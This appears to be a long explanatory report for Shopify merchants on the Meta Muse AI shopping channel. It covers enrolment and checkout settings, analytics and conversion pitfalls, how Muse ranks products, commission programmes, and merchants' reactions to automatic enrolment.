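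Suppose the boot shop wants Muse to recommend its boots but customers to buy on its website, where a fitting guide helps them choose the right size. The owner turns off the managed setting, leaves Meta's Catalog access on and turns off Meta's direct checkout. She also turns off future enrolment, because Shopify might otherwise add a new channel with direct checkout already on.

She can't turn direct checkout off for boots, where the fitting guide is important, and keep it on for socks.

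To check the result, she first reloads the Agentic page and confirms that Catalog access is on and direct checkout is off. Then she searches for her boots in the page's search preview. Finally, someone in the United States can ask Muse for the boots by name and go as far as payment, choosing Deny at the end. If the settings have worked, Muse should send the shopper to the shop's website. Bily doesn't state how long changes to direct checkout take to apply, so the test is worth repeating a week later if Muse still offers payment in the chat.

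The test can mislead her if Muse opens the shop's website in its own browser and fills in the checkout form for the shopper, who stays in the chat. The sale technically happens on the shop's own site, but the customer may never have seen the fitting guide. Turning off direct checkout does not prevent this. She can tell these orders from direct checkout orders by checking her web analytics, which don't record direct checkout.

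If the fitting guide does prevent returns, she should also put its main advice in the product description. Muse may not repeat the advice, but it would be in the data that Muse reads.

### A shop that wants Meta to have none of its product data

An artist who sells prints and doesn't want Meta to have the images or descriptions would turn off the managed setting and future enrolment, then both direct checkout and Catalog access for Meta. The artist can decide separately whether to leave ChatGPT or another channel on.

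Next, if the shop has the Facebook and Instagram channel, the artist opens it and either turns off product syncing or uninstalls the channel. The artist can also add rules for crawlers to robots.txt, but anyone who can open the website can still read the site, and so can an agent that ignores those rules.

After seven days, the artist checks the settings again. The prints will still appear in the search preview because they are still in Shopify Catalog, so seeing them there doesn't mean the change failed. Searching for them in Muse is a more useful test, though not finding them proves little.

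If Muse finds the prints when given the shop's name, it may have read the website. If it keeps suggesting a little-known shop in response to general requests, a product feed is a more likely explanation, because Muse looks at so few web stores each time. An option to pay inside the chat would be even stronger evidence of a feed, if Rijo is right that Muse offers it only for items in Meta's catalogue. In that case, the artist should recheck the older channel and then ask Shopify support why Meta still has the products.

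None of this makes Meta delete what it has already received, so the artist would have to ask Meta separately about deletion. The owner of a store that does not yet qualify for Agentic Storefronts can turn Meta off before Shopify shares anything through the Catalog.

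## Choosing where customers pay and counting the orders

A merchant who lets Meta read her products still has to decide whether shoppers from Muse pay inside Muse through direct checkout or on her own website. The choice affects how much of her shop they see before buying and how much she can find out afterwards, but not the product or its price.

### The same boots bought two ways

Say a shopper in Ohio asks Muse for walking boots and settles on a $140 pair.

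If the shop offers direct checkout, Muse asks the shopper to approve the purchase by pressing Allow. Shopify still handles the payment. According to *Agentic Storefronts*, Shopify's page for merchants, sales in AI chats run through Shopify's own checkout and work with the merchant's payment processor. The shop is still the seller. PPC Land reports that Kaziukėnas, judging from the app's code, thought this route was "most likely" Shop Pay running over the Universal Commerce Protocol. If he was right, the shopper can use the card and address she has saved with Shop Pay.

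On the referral route, Muse sends her to the shop's website, where she can read the fitting guide, look at other boots and pay at the shop's own checkout.

| | Direct checkout in Muse | Referral order |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the purchase | The shopper, when Muse asks | The shopper, by placing the order on the website |
| Who takes the payment | Shopify's checkout, for the merchant | The same |
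| How the shopper can pay | Possibly fewer methods than the shop usually accepts | Any method the shop accepts |
| Where the order appears | In the admin, under Meta | The same |
| Who ships the boots and handles returns | The merchant | The same |
| Who answers questions about the order | The merchant | The same |

If the boots pinch, the customer returns them to the shop under its return policy. But Meta also uses the phrase "return guarantee" for Muse purchases. PPC Land compared that wording with a published list of purchase protections, which has a "refund guarantee" with capped payouts. It warned that those caps may not be the ones that apply to a Muse purchase in the United States. It is unclear who would pay if the shop refused to take back a muddy pair and the customer then claimed under Meta's guarantee.

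A dispute over whether the customer agreed to the purchase could also be awkward, because Meta, not the shop, presumably has the record of her pressing Allow.

### What direct checkout may leave out

Many merchants add a gift message, a choice of delivery day or a mailing-list sign-up box to their checkout. Under Shopify's supplemental terms, these additions may not appear when a shopper pays inside an AI channel. Custom shipping options, payment methods and the handling of abandoned checkouts may also be missing.

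The boot shop's biggest loss may be sign-ups to its mailing list. On its page for merchants, Shopify promises "Your customers. Your data.", and the shop needs the buyer's name and address to send the boots. But an email address on an order isn't permission to send a newsletter. If the checkout in Muse has no sign-up box, the shop may be able to contact the buyer only about that order.

A smaller loss is that a shop may not be able to send reminders to shoppers who abandon a checkout in Muse. On its own website, it can often remind someone who typed in an email address and then left.

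Other shops need their additions. A bakery that needs a delivery date for every cake has a problem if an order arrives without one. Shopify's terms make the merchant responsible for deciding whether a missing feature is a reason to disable the channel. Usually she won't have to disable it, since she can switch off direct checkout for Meta and leave Catalog access on.

### When Shop Pay became available in Muse

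Later coverage didn't settle the launch-day disagreement between Shopify and Meta about whether shoppers could already use Shop Pay in Muse:

- On 9 September, Purva pointed out that Shopify called the option available while Meta called it coming soon.
- On 10 September, TIC's en la Web described Shop Pay as a part that would arrive later.
- On 22 September, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon*, reported that the two companies had announced a partnership to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse.
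- On 23 September, Holloway (2026), in *Shopify shares jump 8% as Meta's Muse AI agent adds Shop Pay*, wrote as if Muse already had it.
- On 1 October, Kitson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users*, still put it in the future.

Meta was probably right about launch day. It runs the Muse app, so it was better placed to know what users could do there. The partnership announcement also makes little sense if Shop Pay had already been working for everyone for two weeks. Lütke said its purpose was "to enable" the checkout, which is an odd way to describe something already in use. Shopify's launch post may have described the finished design, or a version that only some users had.

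The later reports are weaker evidence. Holloway was explaining a rise in Shopify's share price, and investors can react to an announcement long before it leads to any sales. Kitson credits the story to another outlet, Emerce, and may have been retelling the September news, so his use of "soon" doesn't prove that Shop Pay was still missing on 1 October. Albu reported on 22 September that neither company had given a timeline for bringing the checkout to all Muse users.

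The partnership and the merchant's controls for direct checkout are well documented, but as of December 2026 it is still unclear whether every Muse user can pay with Shop Pay, and there is no firm date for when the first users could.

Before choosing Deny, a merchant can check whether direct checkout works for her shop by asking someone in the United States to start a purchase in Muse and look for Shop Pay. If Shop Pay appears, direct checkout works for that user and that product. If it doesn't, the user may not have the feature yet, or the product may not qualify.

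The uncertainty matters most for a shop that has left the managed setting on, because the shop could start taking orders inside Muse the day Shop Pay reaches its customers, without the merchant doing anything.

An early order from a Muse user does not prove that Shop Pay was working, because Muse could also pay with Link or fill in the shop's own checkout form.

### Limits and fees

The known limits on direct checkout come from Purva's summary of Shopify's documentation for Meta, which Purva wrote the day after the launch. Under these limits, the boot shop could sell an ordinary pair of boots inside Muse to a customer in the United States, but not a monthly sock subscription, a bundle of boots and wax, a pair with the buyer's initials on the heel, or a wholesale-only line.

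Muse may still send a shopper to the website for the set of boots and wax. The restriction to American customers made little difference while Muse was available only in the United States, but it could matter as Meta opens Muse to other countries.

According to Purva, Shopify charges no extra selling fee, so the merchant pays only the standard payment-processing fees. If the boot shop's processor charged a hypothetical 2.9% plus 30 cents, the fee on a $140 pair would be $4.36, whether the customer paid in Muse or on the website. A merchant who agrees to pay commission to have her products promoted would owe that separately.

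Two other pieces of evidence fit parts of this account, though neither confirms Meta's current rules. Before Meta joined, Aimerce, which sells tracking software to Shopify merchants, described the same fee rule for direct checkout in Google's AI services and Copilot. The error that stopped merchants from saving bundles in the spring came from a similar limit in Copilot.

Shopify can change the countries, excluded products and selling fee for direct checkout, and it has revised its supplemental terms since Purva wrote. A merchant should check all three on Shopify's help page for the Meta channel before basing prices or a product range on direct checkout.

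### What website analytics miss

Most shops measure their sales with small pieces of code called pixels. When a shopper opens a page, the code runs in her browser and sends a message to a service such as Google Analytics. The service can link a purchase to the pages she looked at and the advert or search that brought her to the shop.

In direct checkout the shopper never opens a page on the merchant's website, so the tracking code there doesn't run. Purva reports that neither Google Analytics nor a merchant's custom browser pixels fire. The merchant still receives the order and the money, but neither appears in Google Analytics.

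Two other records remain. Shopify lists the order in the admin and attributes it to Meta. It also sends two server-to-server events, one when a direct checkout starts and one when it is complete. These messages go directly from Shopify's computers to another company's, without using the shopper's browser.

A merchant who records when shoppers start and finish checkout can work out how many give up while paying. If 50 start and 25 finish, half gave up. These events don't show which products the shoppers compared first, or whether they had noticed an Instagram advert a week earlier.

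A small shop that just wants to know how many boots it sold through Meta can read the number in the admin. Aimerce, which has a product to sell, therefore overstates the case when it calls server-side tracking "the only reliable way to capture those conversions". Server-side tracking is more useful to a shop that feeds its sales into advertising software, because that software would otherwise miss every order placed inside Muse. Meta's Automatic Events feature doesn't capture those orders either. Purva explains that it detects actions on an advertiser's website, and an order placed inside Muse involves none.

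### A worked example: 40 orders and 600 visits

Shopify's reports for AI channels include sales, orders, visits to the online store and the store's conversion rate (the share of visits that end in a purchase). According to Purva, the sales figure combines direct checkout with referral orders. A merchant who divides one figure by another can therefore easily get a wrong answer.

Take a hypothetical month in which the boot shop gets 40 orders through Meta:

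| | Orders | Website visits | Orders per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct checkout | 25 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Referral | 15 | 600 | 2.5% |
| Both together | 40 | 600 | 6.7%, which is misleading |

The website's conversion rate for shoppers from Meta is 2.5%, or 15 orders from 600 visits. Dividing all 40 orders by the 600 visits gives 6.7%, which is too high because 25 of the buyers never visited the website.

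If the merchant's other visitors also buy at a rate of 2.5%, the wrong figure makes shoppers from Muse look nearly three times as likely to buy once they reach her site. She might then pay for more traffic from Meta, even though those visitors are no more likely to buy than the others.

Google Analytics would mislead her in the opposite direction, because it can record at most the 15 referral orders and misses the other 25. If every order is for one $140 pair, Meta brought in $5,600, but Google Analytics shows at most $2,100. It could show even less, because some shoppers block tracking code or refuse cookies, and some arrive without any sign of where they came from. Google Analytics labels visits of unknown origin "Direct", which is unrelated to direct checkout.

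Now suppose she turns off direct checkout. Muse sends the 25 shoppers who would have paid in the chat to her website instead, and 10 of them still buy. Everything else stays the same. Her site now has 625 visits from Meta and 25 orders, so its conversion rate rises from 2.5% to 4%. Google Analytics can now record up to 25 orders instead of 15. Both numbers have improved, but the shop has sold 15 fewer pairs of boots. To judge the change, she should compare total Meta orders in the admin before and after.

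### Separating the two kinds of order

To do the calculation properly, a merchant needs to know which orders came through direct checkout and which through her website. Shopify's combined sales figure doesn't separate the two. If she collects the server-to-server events, the completed checkouts should match the direct orders. If she doesn't, but her analytics record order numbers, she can compare them with the Meta orders in the admin. Orders that appear in both places went through the website, and those that appear only in the admin are probably direct checkout orders, though some could be website orders that the tracking missed.

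Larger shops often send their orders to separate accounting or warehouse software, which also has to recognise the ones from Meta. In *AI Agent initiated orders*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, one person replied that Shopify would treat each AI platform as its own sales channel, and that other software should be able to read the channel from the order. The original questioner then asked whether the channel's name is a fixed code or just a label for people to read. If it's only a label, a report that searches for "Meta" could stop working when Shopify changes the wording. A developer can avoid relying on the label by checking a real order for a fixed identifier.

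Orders that Muse places through its own browser are harder to classify, because the tracking code may run as it would for a human visitor. Google Analytics filters out known automated visitors, but Amazon has complained that Muse doesn't identify itself, so these visits may well be counted as human. Shopify also might not credit them to Meta if Muse went straight to the website without following a link from the channel.

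Some of the 600 visits in the example could therefore be Muse opening pages for shoppers who never saw them. If Muse made 100 of the visits and none led to an order, people made the other 500 visits and all 15 purchases, so their conversion rate was 3%.

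## Judging whether the channel is worth keeping

Enrolment doesn't guarantee that Muse will show a store's products, or that they will sell if it does. Most published figures cover only one of these stages, so a merchant has to check enrolment, display and sales separately.

| Stage | What it means | Where a merchant can check |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | Meta may read the products | Meta's Catalog access on the Agentic page |
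| Shown | Muse puts a product in front of a shopper | Test questions in Muse, and visits from Meta |
| Sold | The shopper places an order | Meta's orders in the admin |

### How many people use Muse

On 21 October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) describes these as accounts set up in a month and a half. Some account holders may have tried Muse only once or may use it only to sort email, so the number of accounts doesn't measure the number of shoppers.

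Narrower figures came out about three weeks earlier. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* drew on internal Meta data, and Hutchinson (2026) reported similar figures on 1 October in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 5 million, around 1 October | Downloads of the Muse app |
| More than 4 million, around 1 October | People who used Muse in some way at least once a week |
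| More than 3 million, around 1 October | People who gave Muse at least one prompt a week |
| More than 10 million, 21 October | People who had set up Muse |
| About a quarter of those 10 million | People who used Muse every day |

Zuckerberg also said that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was over $200, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Reports of the call differ on how many people had bought something. *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, puts it at more than a quarter of users. The Ukrainian report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) applies the quarter figure only to "engaged" users.

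A quarter of the 10 million accounts would be 2.5 million buyers, a quarter of the 4 million weekly users would be 1 million, and a quarter of the daily users would be about 625,000. The narrower reading is probably safer, because a reporter is more likely to drop a word like "engaged" than to invent it.

Not all of these buyers were customers of Shopify stores, since Muse users can also book travel or buy from large retailers. A few expensive purchases can also raise an average. Some of the 10 million are in Canada, where customers can't use direct checkout.

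Manic was right to be careful with "the shopper count", which he listed among the things he wanted to explain to merchants on 2 October. Muse opened to the public on 8 September, so any shopper count quoted on launch day could only describe potential users, such as the audience of Meta's other apps or people with Shop Pay accounts.

### Which products Muse shows

The best public evidence of how Muse chooses products is a set of shopping instructions that Rijo described on 11 October. The marketing company Profound supplied the file, dated 25 September, and the publication State of Brand analysed it on 8 October.

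Profound has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells software that tracks how AI agents treat brands, and on 3 December Profound (2026) announced a product for identifying personal AI agents and following them through a brand's website. It also warned that Meta may have changed the file since September. With that caution, the instructions were roughly as follows:

1. Muse searches a product catalogue and the open web for each request, unless the shopper wants only Facebook Marketplace listings. On the web, it looks at no more than three stores and returns no more than ten products.
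2. Muse discards products that do not match the request, do not look high quality, or cost much more or less than is normal for that type of product.
3. Muse ranks what is left. The instructions call it "imperative" that the top five picks come from well-known merchants or websites.
4. Muse offers checkout in the chat only for items in Meta's catalogue.

Muse also favours brands and retailers that sell directly, rather than resellers. If the shopper names a brand, the catalogue search puts that brand's own store first.

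The boot shop could lose out in ways its owner would not expect. If walking boots normally cost $90 to $180 and she marks last year's pairs down to $45 to attract attention, the price filter could remove them, even though Muse's first instruction is to save the shopper money. The preference for direct sellers would help a shop that makes its own boots but not one that resells other companies' boots.

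Profound also tested Muse with 50 prompts from one retail category, all through one account. Rijo reports these results for a typical prompt:

| | Meta's catalogue | Muse's web search |
|---|---|---|
| Products found | About 60 | 4 |
| Merchants | 30 | 2 |
| Products shown to the shopper | 2 | 4 |

On these figures, Muse showed about one in 30 of the products it found in the catalogue and all those it found on the web. Jennifer Zou, an economist at Profound, said Muse placed "much more weight" on the web results. She thought the catalogue supplied so many candidates because it was cheaper to search.

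The sample is too small to estimate the boot shop's real chances, and Profound called its own study exploratory. It is also unclear how much of Meta's catalogue comes from Shopify Catalog. But the pattern helps explain how a merchant's products can be available to Muse in every relevant search and still almost never appear.

The catalogue may be a little-known shop's only realistic route into Muse, because Muse visits so few stores on the web. Neely (2026) points out in *Meta Muse shortlist rules compress discovery* that the reporting does not explain how Muse picks the three stores. Merchants that Muse does not pick never find out that they were passed over.

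The owner can learn a little by asking Muse for "waterproof women's walking boots under $150" without naming her shop. Profound's *How does personal context change LLM responses?* covers 2,240 shopping answers from ChatGPT and Muse Spark, a Meta model, and finds that details about a user's work, hobbies and equipment change which products the AI recommends. If Muse has information that she runs a boot shop, it might show her different boots than it would show a stranger, so she should ask other people to try the same request.

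### Whether an agent can answer a shopper's questions

Even if Muse shows the boots, the shopper in Ohio may want to know whether they will arrive before a hike on Saturday, and whether she can cancel if they won't.

Hunt (2026) tested top Shopify stores and found that AI agents could build a checkout but often could not answer basic questions about delivery or cancellation. He reported the results on 14 October in *Your Store Is "Agent-Ready" By Default, We Tested 122 Shopify Stores*.

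A likely reason is that a checkout needs the product, size, price and address, which Shopify stores in much the same form for every shop. But delivery and cancellation rules differ from shop to shop. A merchant may explain them on a long policy page, or make the delivery date depend on the customer's postcode and the time of the order.

Hunt chose top stores, which can usually afford developers, so the gap is probably not just a result of merchants' inexperience. But these stores are not a random sample of Shopify merchants, and a small shop with one flat delivery price may be easier for an agent to interpret than a large retailer with six delivery options.

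Shopify does offer a tool for this. When it introduced Agentic Storefronts, Shopify said that merchants could use its Knowledge Base app to give agents their policies and answers to common questions. That was nine months before Muse launched, so a merchant should not assume that Muse uses those answers. She can ask Muse:

- when the boots would reach a particular US address;
- whether a customer can cancel an order an hour after placing it;
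- who pays for the return if the boots don't fit.

If Muse answers these questions incorrectly, the merchant can shorten the policy page, add the answers to the Knowledge Base app, and put the most important one in the product description. A short statement such as "Ships within two working days from Oregon" is harder to misread than three paragraphs about carriers.

### Whether AI channels bring more sales

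Shopify has published encouraging figures about AI shopping, but a merchant cannot predict sales through Muse from them. In June Shopify claimed that product data it supplies "drives 2x more conversion in AI chats". Shero Commerce's *Commerce Jam August 2026 Edition* (2026), an agency's account of Shopify's second-quarter earnings call, reports that the Catalog converts at twice the rate of general search, and that visitors from AI search convert about 80% better than those from traditional unpaid search.

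All of these figures predate Muse. They are also conversion rates, and a shop can have a high rate but very few sales. If a shop normally sells to 2% of its visitors from unpaid search, a rate 80% higher for visitors from AI channels would be 3.6%. With 50 such visitors a month, that is about two orders a month.

The comparison may also make the AI channels look better than they are. A shopper who has spent ten minutes discussing boots with an assistant has often nearly decided by the time she reaches the shop, while someone who clicks a search result may have only just started looking. The first shopper is more likely to buy on that visit, but she might have bought the same boots after an ordinary search anyway.

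### Commission on promoted products

Shopify has also started paying AI companies for some of the sales they bring. *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent* (Manic, 30 October 2026) reports a base commission of 0.3% on orders for promoted products, which Shopify pays and stores can add to.

Shopify's *Earn with promoted placements* describes a programme for AI companies that already search the Catalog. It is open only by invitation while Shopify tests it. Once a company joins and turns on commission for its searches, Shopify may mix promoted products into the ranked results. If a shopper clicks through and buys within seven days, the company earns 0.3% of the order.

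A merchant who wants to offer more does so through Shop Campaigns, Shopify's advertising programme for its own shopping app. The extra commission applies only in the United States, and only when the shopper completes the purchase in the Shop app or on shop.com. Shopify uses a total rate of 1.5% as an example, of which the store's share would be 1.2%. On a $100 order, that gives:

| | From Shopify | From the store's campaign | The AI company earns |
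|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | $0.30 | Nothing | $0.30 |
| Campaign, purchase completed in Shop | $0.30 | $1.20 | $1.50 |
| Campaign, purchase completed elsewhere | $0.30 | Nothing | $0.30 |

The commission covers every eligible item in the order. If the shopper clicks on $100 boots and adds $20 socks, the base commission rises to 36 cents. If she returns everything, Shopify reverses the commission.

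The store's contribution is new. In an earlier version of the page, Shopify described it as something merchants could offer "in the future". A merchant who already runs Shop Campaigns should check whether she has external platforms turned on. Shopify counts AI companies that use the Catalog as external platforms, so if the setting is on, she may be offering them commission through a campaign she set up for something else. The campaign also sends shoppers to Shop instead of the merchant's own website, where the fitting guide is.

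It is unclear whether Muse takes part in the programme. Shopify does not name Meta or Muse in the terms, and an AI channel can show products from the Catalog without joining.

A merchant might be able to tell from her web analytics whether Meta is taking part in the programme. Shopify adds a code called shcgid to the product links it gives to authorised companies in the programme, but not to those it gives to unauthorised ones. If visits from Muse have shcgid in their web addresses, Meta is probably taking part. If the code is missing, Meta may still use the programme for other searches.

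Even if Meta has joined the programme, the base commission rate is unlikely to influence Muse's recommendations much. If 2.5 million people each made one $200 purchase through Muse, and every purchase earned the commission, Meta would receive $1.5 million. Its advertising brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Osmonbekov. Extra commission from a store could give an AI company a stronger reason to favour a product, but an order through Muse's direct checkout would not qualify. Shopify requires companies in the programme to label promoted products and tell shoppers that the company may earn a commission.

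Meta's planned fee could matter more to merchants. Zuckerberg said Meta intends to charge businesses when Muse helps them complete a sale, and Сизов describes the fee as a percentage. Neither report gives a rate or a starting date. On Shopify's second-quarter call, before Muse existed, its president, Harley Finkelstein, said Shopify charged no new fees on orders through AI agents. His statement did not cover fees charged by Meta.

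### A review after one month

A merchant can do a useful review in an afternoon. She should wait until most of the month's customers can no longer return their purchases, because a sale that looks profitable on the 30th may come back on the 10th. Then she can go through five things:

1. **Orders.** Count all Meta orders in the admin, and keep direct checkout and referral orders apart where possible.
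2. **Returns.** Compare the return rate with the shop's usual rate, and read the reasons customers gave.
3. **Margin.** Subtract the cost of the goods, delivery, payment fees, returns and any commission.
4. **Wrong claims.** Ask Muse the same few questions about the best-selling products each week and keep the answers. Customers' messages may reveal other mistakes, such as a promise that water-resistant boots are waterproof.
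5. **Sales that would have happened anyway.** Look for buyers who had ordered before, and ask new ones whether they already knew the shop.

In the hypothetical month from earlier, the shop receives 40 Meta orders for $140 boots. Each pair costs the shop $80 to buy and $12 to deliver, and the payment fee is $4.36, which leaves $43.64. Customers return six pairs in good condition. Each return costs the shop $26.36: the original delivery, a $10 return label and the payment fee, which it does not get back. The owner finds that ten of the customers who kept their boots had bought from her before and would probably have come back without Muse.

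| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Margin on the 34 pairs that customers kept | $1,483.76 |
| Cost of six returns | −$158.16 |
| Margin on ten sales that would have happened anyway | −$436.40 |
| What Meta added | $889.20 |

The channel brought in $5,600 of orders but added less than $900 to what the shop earned. That is still worth having if monitoring Muse takes only an hour or two a month. If Meta charged a 5% fee, or $7 a pair, on the 34 pairs that customers kept, the gain would fall by $238 to $651.20. The shop would pay $70 of that $238 on sales to customers it already had.

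The figure of ten is the least certain in the table. Customers who asked Muse for the shop by name are the most likely to have bought anyway, but the merchant usually cannot see what they typed. She could turn Meta off for a month and compare total sales, but a small shop would learn little from that. If it normally sells 400 pairs a month, chance alone could easily move the total by 20 either way, and Christmas or a wet October could move it much further. Asking each new customer "How did you first hear of us?" is cheaper and probably more informative.

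A shop with only three Meta orders cannot calculate a meaningful return rate, but it can check Muse's answers about its products for errors. If the errors come from a vague product description, the merchant can rewrite it and test again. If customers who buy in the chat often return boots because they don't fit, and website customers rarely do, the merchant can turn off direct checkout for Meta and leave Catalog access on.

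## How merchants and commentators reacted

Few merchants have commented publicly on the Meta channel. Most of the comment on it in September and October 2026 came from journalists, consultants and software companies. The angriest complaints from merchants came earlier, in January and March, when Shopify was adding ChatGPT and other assistants, and were about Agentic Storefronts as a whole.

Merchants may have kept quiet about the Meta enrolment because they didn't mind, or because they had already complained and were tired of it. Many may not have known. Because enrolment was automatic, nothing prompted merchants to react, so their silence is weak evidence that they agreed.

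### Whether Shopify should have asked first

On 10 September, TIC's en la Web, a Spanish site about web design and online marketing, objected that most merchants never open advanced settings until something goes wrong, so the default determines whether most stores take part. The post was also scathing about Shopify's assurance that merchants needed no extra setup. It said they needed none because Shopify had done it for them, and that the real beneficiary was Meta, which could have millions of products the next day. The byline is "Editor WP-CLI", and WP-CLI is a tool for managing WordPress sites, so it is unclear who wrote the post or whether the author sells anything to merchants.

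The author gave no figures for how many merchants check their settings. Neither did Manic, who claimed in January that most merchants hadn't read Shopify's first notice about AI channels. Manic helps companies prepare their websites for AI agents, so he benefits when merchants take an interest in the subject. He argued that a store that opts out may become invisible to people who shop through an assistant, while a store that stays in lets the assistant decide how its brand appears. He saw drawbacks either way, but he thought the worst option was to accept the default without reading the notice, which is what most merchants did if his claim is right.

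Shopify's case is partly about speed. When it launched Agentic Storefronts in December 2025, its vice president of product, Vanessa Lee, said that new shopping experiences were appearing every few weeks and that Shopify would make sure its merchants were there. The shared Catalog also saves merchants from building a feed for each assistant.

The default also helps the merchants TIC's en la Web was worried about. If Shopify had waited for permission, an owner who never opens her settings would be missing from every assistant, probably without realising it. *Shopify Brings Merchant Catalogs to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Copilot*, a report on the December launch by the payments trade site PYMNTS, says small merchants are most at risk when AI can't read their product data, because they rely on other companies to bring them new customers. That is a good argument for AI channels in general, but a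 weaker one for Muse, which prefers well-known merchants for its top picks.

A Shopify spokesperson also told Steiner, who writes for the sellers' news site EcommerceBytes, in January that merchants "have full control over where they sell". This is a fair reply to merchants who dislike a channel, but that control only helps those who know the channel exists.

Asking merchants would not have been much of a burden. Shopify named six channels between December 2025 and September 2026, so asking about each would have meant six questions in nine months. Or Shopify could have asked once, with no answer preselected, whether to add future channels automatically. Some merchants would have ignored the question and missed a few sales. The rest would have had the same convenience as now, and Shopify would have known that they wanted it.

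A channel can also change after a merchant has joined. Hutchinson reported on 22 September, two weeks after the sharing began, that Shopify's partnership with Meta would let Muse negotiate prices for its users. It is unclear how Muse would bargain with a shop that has fixed prices, but many merchants would want to know about the negotiating before it started.

### The complaints of January and March 2026

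In an email on 12 January, Shopify told merchants they were "in control" and could turn off individual channels at any time. Some sellers objected at once, including a seller of "anti-AI" art whom Steiner found asking on Bluesky for a way to turn the feature off before it started.

Aeolidia, a design studio that works with small online shops, tried to calm its readers. Its early 2026 newsletter, *AI shopping?*, called shop owners "understandably upset and confused" and criticised Shopify's "bad timing and relentless positivity", but it also told owners they would be able to opt out in the admin once a channel launched, without emailing anyone. The studio's clients include Shopify merchants, so it had some interest in keeping them on the platform, but it was also just repeating what Shopify had promised.

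The owner of Alternate Histories, an art business, took the promise seriously and set a reminder. The owner checked the Shopify admin every day until March, when ChatGPT appeared there with no way to remove it.

Other sellers had the same experience. SellsLetter's unsigned summary, *Shopify Sellers Raise Concerns Over Unwanted Agentic Storefronts and Hidden Opt-Outs*, covers a discussion titled "Agentic Storefronts - I thought we could opt out???". The seller who started it quoted the January email back to Shopify. People in the discussion also worried about a possible 4% commission, and some considered moving to WooCommerce, a rival system. The January email had said that if a channel charged a fee, merchants would have to opt in to keep selling there after a free trial.

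Shopify had told merchants in its March email, which Modern Retail reviewed, that they would be able to "modify settings" for the ChatGPT channel. This was a smaller promise than the one in January, because a merchant can modify a channel's settings without being able to leave it. Shopify seems to have offered roughly that in March.

Moving to another platform is a poor remedy for a small business. The studio Alternate Histories had made about a third of its sales through Shopify and another third through Etsy the year before. Etsy was also sharing listings with AI services, and the owner expected to have to close the studio after giving up both platforms.

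Parts of the complaint don't hold up. The owner accused the platforms of introducing the feature quietly, but had learned of it from Shopify's emails. The owner also guessed that the companies had planned an opt-out and dropped it when they realised how many sellers would use it. There is no evidence for this, and Shopify later let merchants withdraw Catalog access from individual channels, which counts against it.

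The main complaint was justified, because Shopify had promised merchants a choice and in March some of them couldn't find it. The controls for Catalog access and direct checkout were both there when Meta joined in September, so the complaint doesn't apply to Meta. But merchants who remember the problem in March have reason to check the settings themselves.

### Whether the merchant keeps the customer

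Many commentators worried that shoppers would stop seeing merchants' own online shops. TIC's en la Web pointed out that a buyer who comes through Muse may never open the home page or browse the accessories. Manic had raised a similar worry about ChatGPT in January, asking whether buyers would remember the brand or only that the assistant had found them a good deal.

Ehsan (2026) argued in *Shopify Merchants Could Get AI Orders Without Shoppers Visiting Their Websites* that a merchant who sells through Muse keeps the sale but loses the browsing session, the chance to display other products, and the data about shoppers' behaviour that she could use to advertise to them later. He wrote the article for investors and published it on 16 September on 24/7 Wall St., a financial site that earns money from sponsored and affiliate links.

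Shopify responds that merchants own the customer relationship and decide where their product data goes. Hasmord's *Your Digital Assistant Can Shop Now* (2026), a software vendor's blog post from 23 September, likewise emphasises that the catalogue, stock and checkout stay with the merchant even when Muse finds the product. Aeolidia had said much the same in the winter, adding that orders come with full customer information.

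Shopify's comments are about the order itself, while its critics are concerned with the shopping that comes before it. For example, a boot shop that sells a pair through direct checkout doesn't learn that the buyer hesitated over a cheaper pair, and it can't suggest socks to her. A merchant who objects to this can turn off direct checkout.

No setting gives merchants data on shoppers who never buy. TIC's en la Web asked how a merchant could learn how many conversations had mentioned her brand without leading to a click, or how often Muse had recommended a competitor because its product data was better organised. Google's free Search Console shows site owners how often their pages appeared in search results and for which queries. Shopify's reports don't seem to offer anything as detailed for conversations in Muse.

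When an AI assistant gets something wrong, the shop usually has to deal with it. In January, Steiner described sellers' fear that a chatbot would manage the sale, shut them out of customer service and leave them to handle the returns. TIC's en la Web made the same point about Muse, writing that the merchant has to answer when a customer emails about a promise from Muse that wasn't in the listing. A Reuters report that Ehsan mentions makes the worry more credible, because it described reliability and privacy problems in Meta's internal tests of Muse.

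Shopify counters that AI channels bring additional shoppers instead of diverting existing ones. According to Ehsan, the company says that visits from traditional search have grown 1.3-fold over two years, and that traffic and orders from AI both tripled in one year. These figures cover the whole platform, so they can rise because more stores have joined or large brands are doing well, even while the boot shop loses visitors. Ehsan considered it an open question whether Muse would add sales or take them from elsewhere.

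### What the companies have agreed about money

Ehsan also objected that the commercial terms of orders through Muse were undisclosed, and he didn't think Shopify's assurance about fees covered an arrangement with Meta. According to Purva, Shopify charges no extra selling fee on the Meta channel, so Ehsan was too cautious on that point. He was right to be wary of Meta, though, because Zuckerberg has since announced plans for a fee. It is still unclear what, if anything, Meta and Shopify pay each other.

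TIC's en la Web suspected that Muse might choose products because of commercial deals that merchants didn't know about. The post offered no evidence, and there is still none that Muse does this. But by the end of October Shopify was running a programme that pays AI companies a commission on promoted products, so the general worry was reasonable.

Shopify's earlier statements had given merchants little reason to expect this. When Steiner asked in January whether Shopify planned to make money from visibility or sales in AI checkouts, the spokesperson said no, and added that Shopify wins when its merchants win. The commission doesn't clearly contradict that answer, because it goes to the AI companies, but a merchant who read the answer in January could easily have concluded that nobody would pay for visibility.

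### Artists and their images

Better sales figures wouldn't resolve artists' objections. In *AI Opt-Out/Disable Feature Request*, a thread on Shopify's community forum, an artist said they felt betrayed after finding no way to keep products out of ChatGPT and similar programs except by unlisting them. The artist feared that other people would use the images to generate new ones. Shopping Cart Mover's *Shopify & AI* gives the artist's username as atmos-art. The thread predates Muse, so the artist wasn't responding to Meta.

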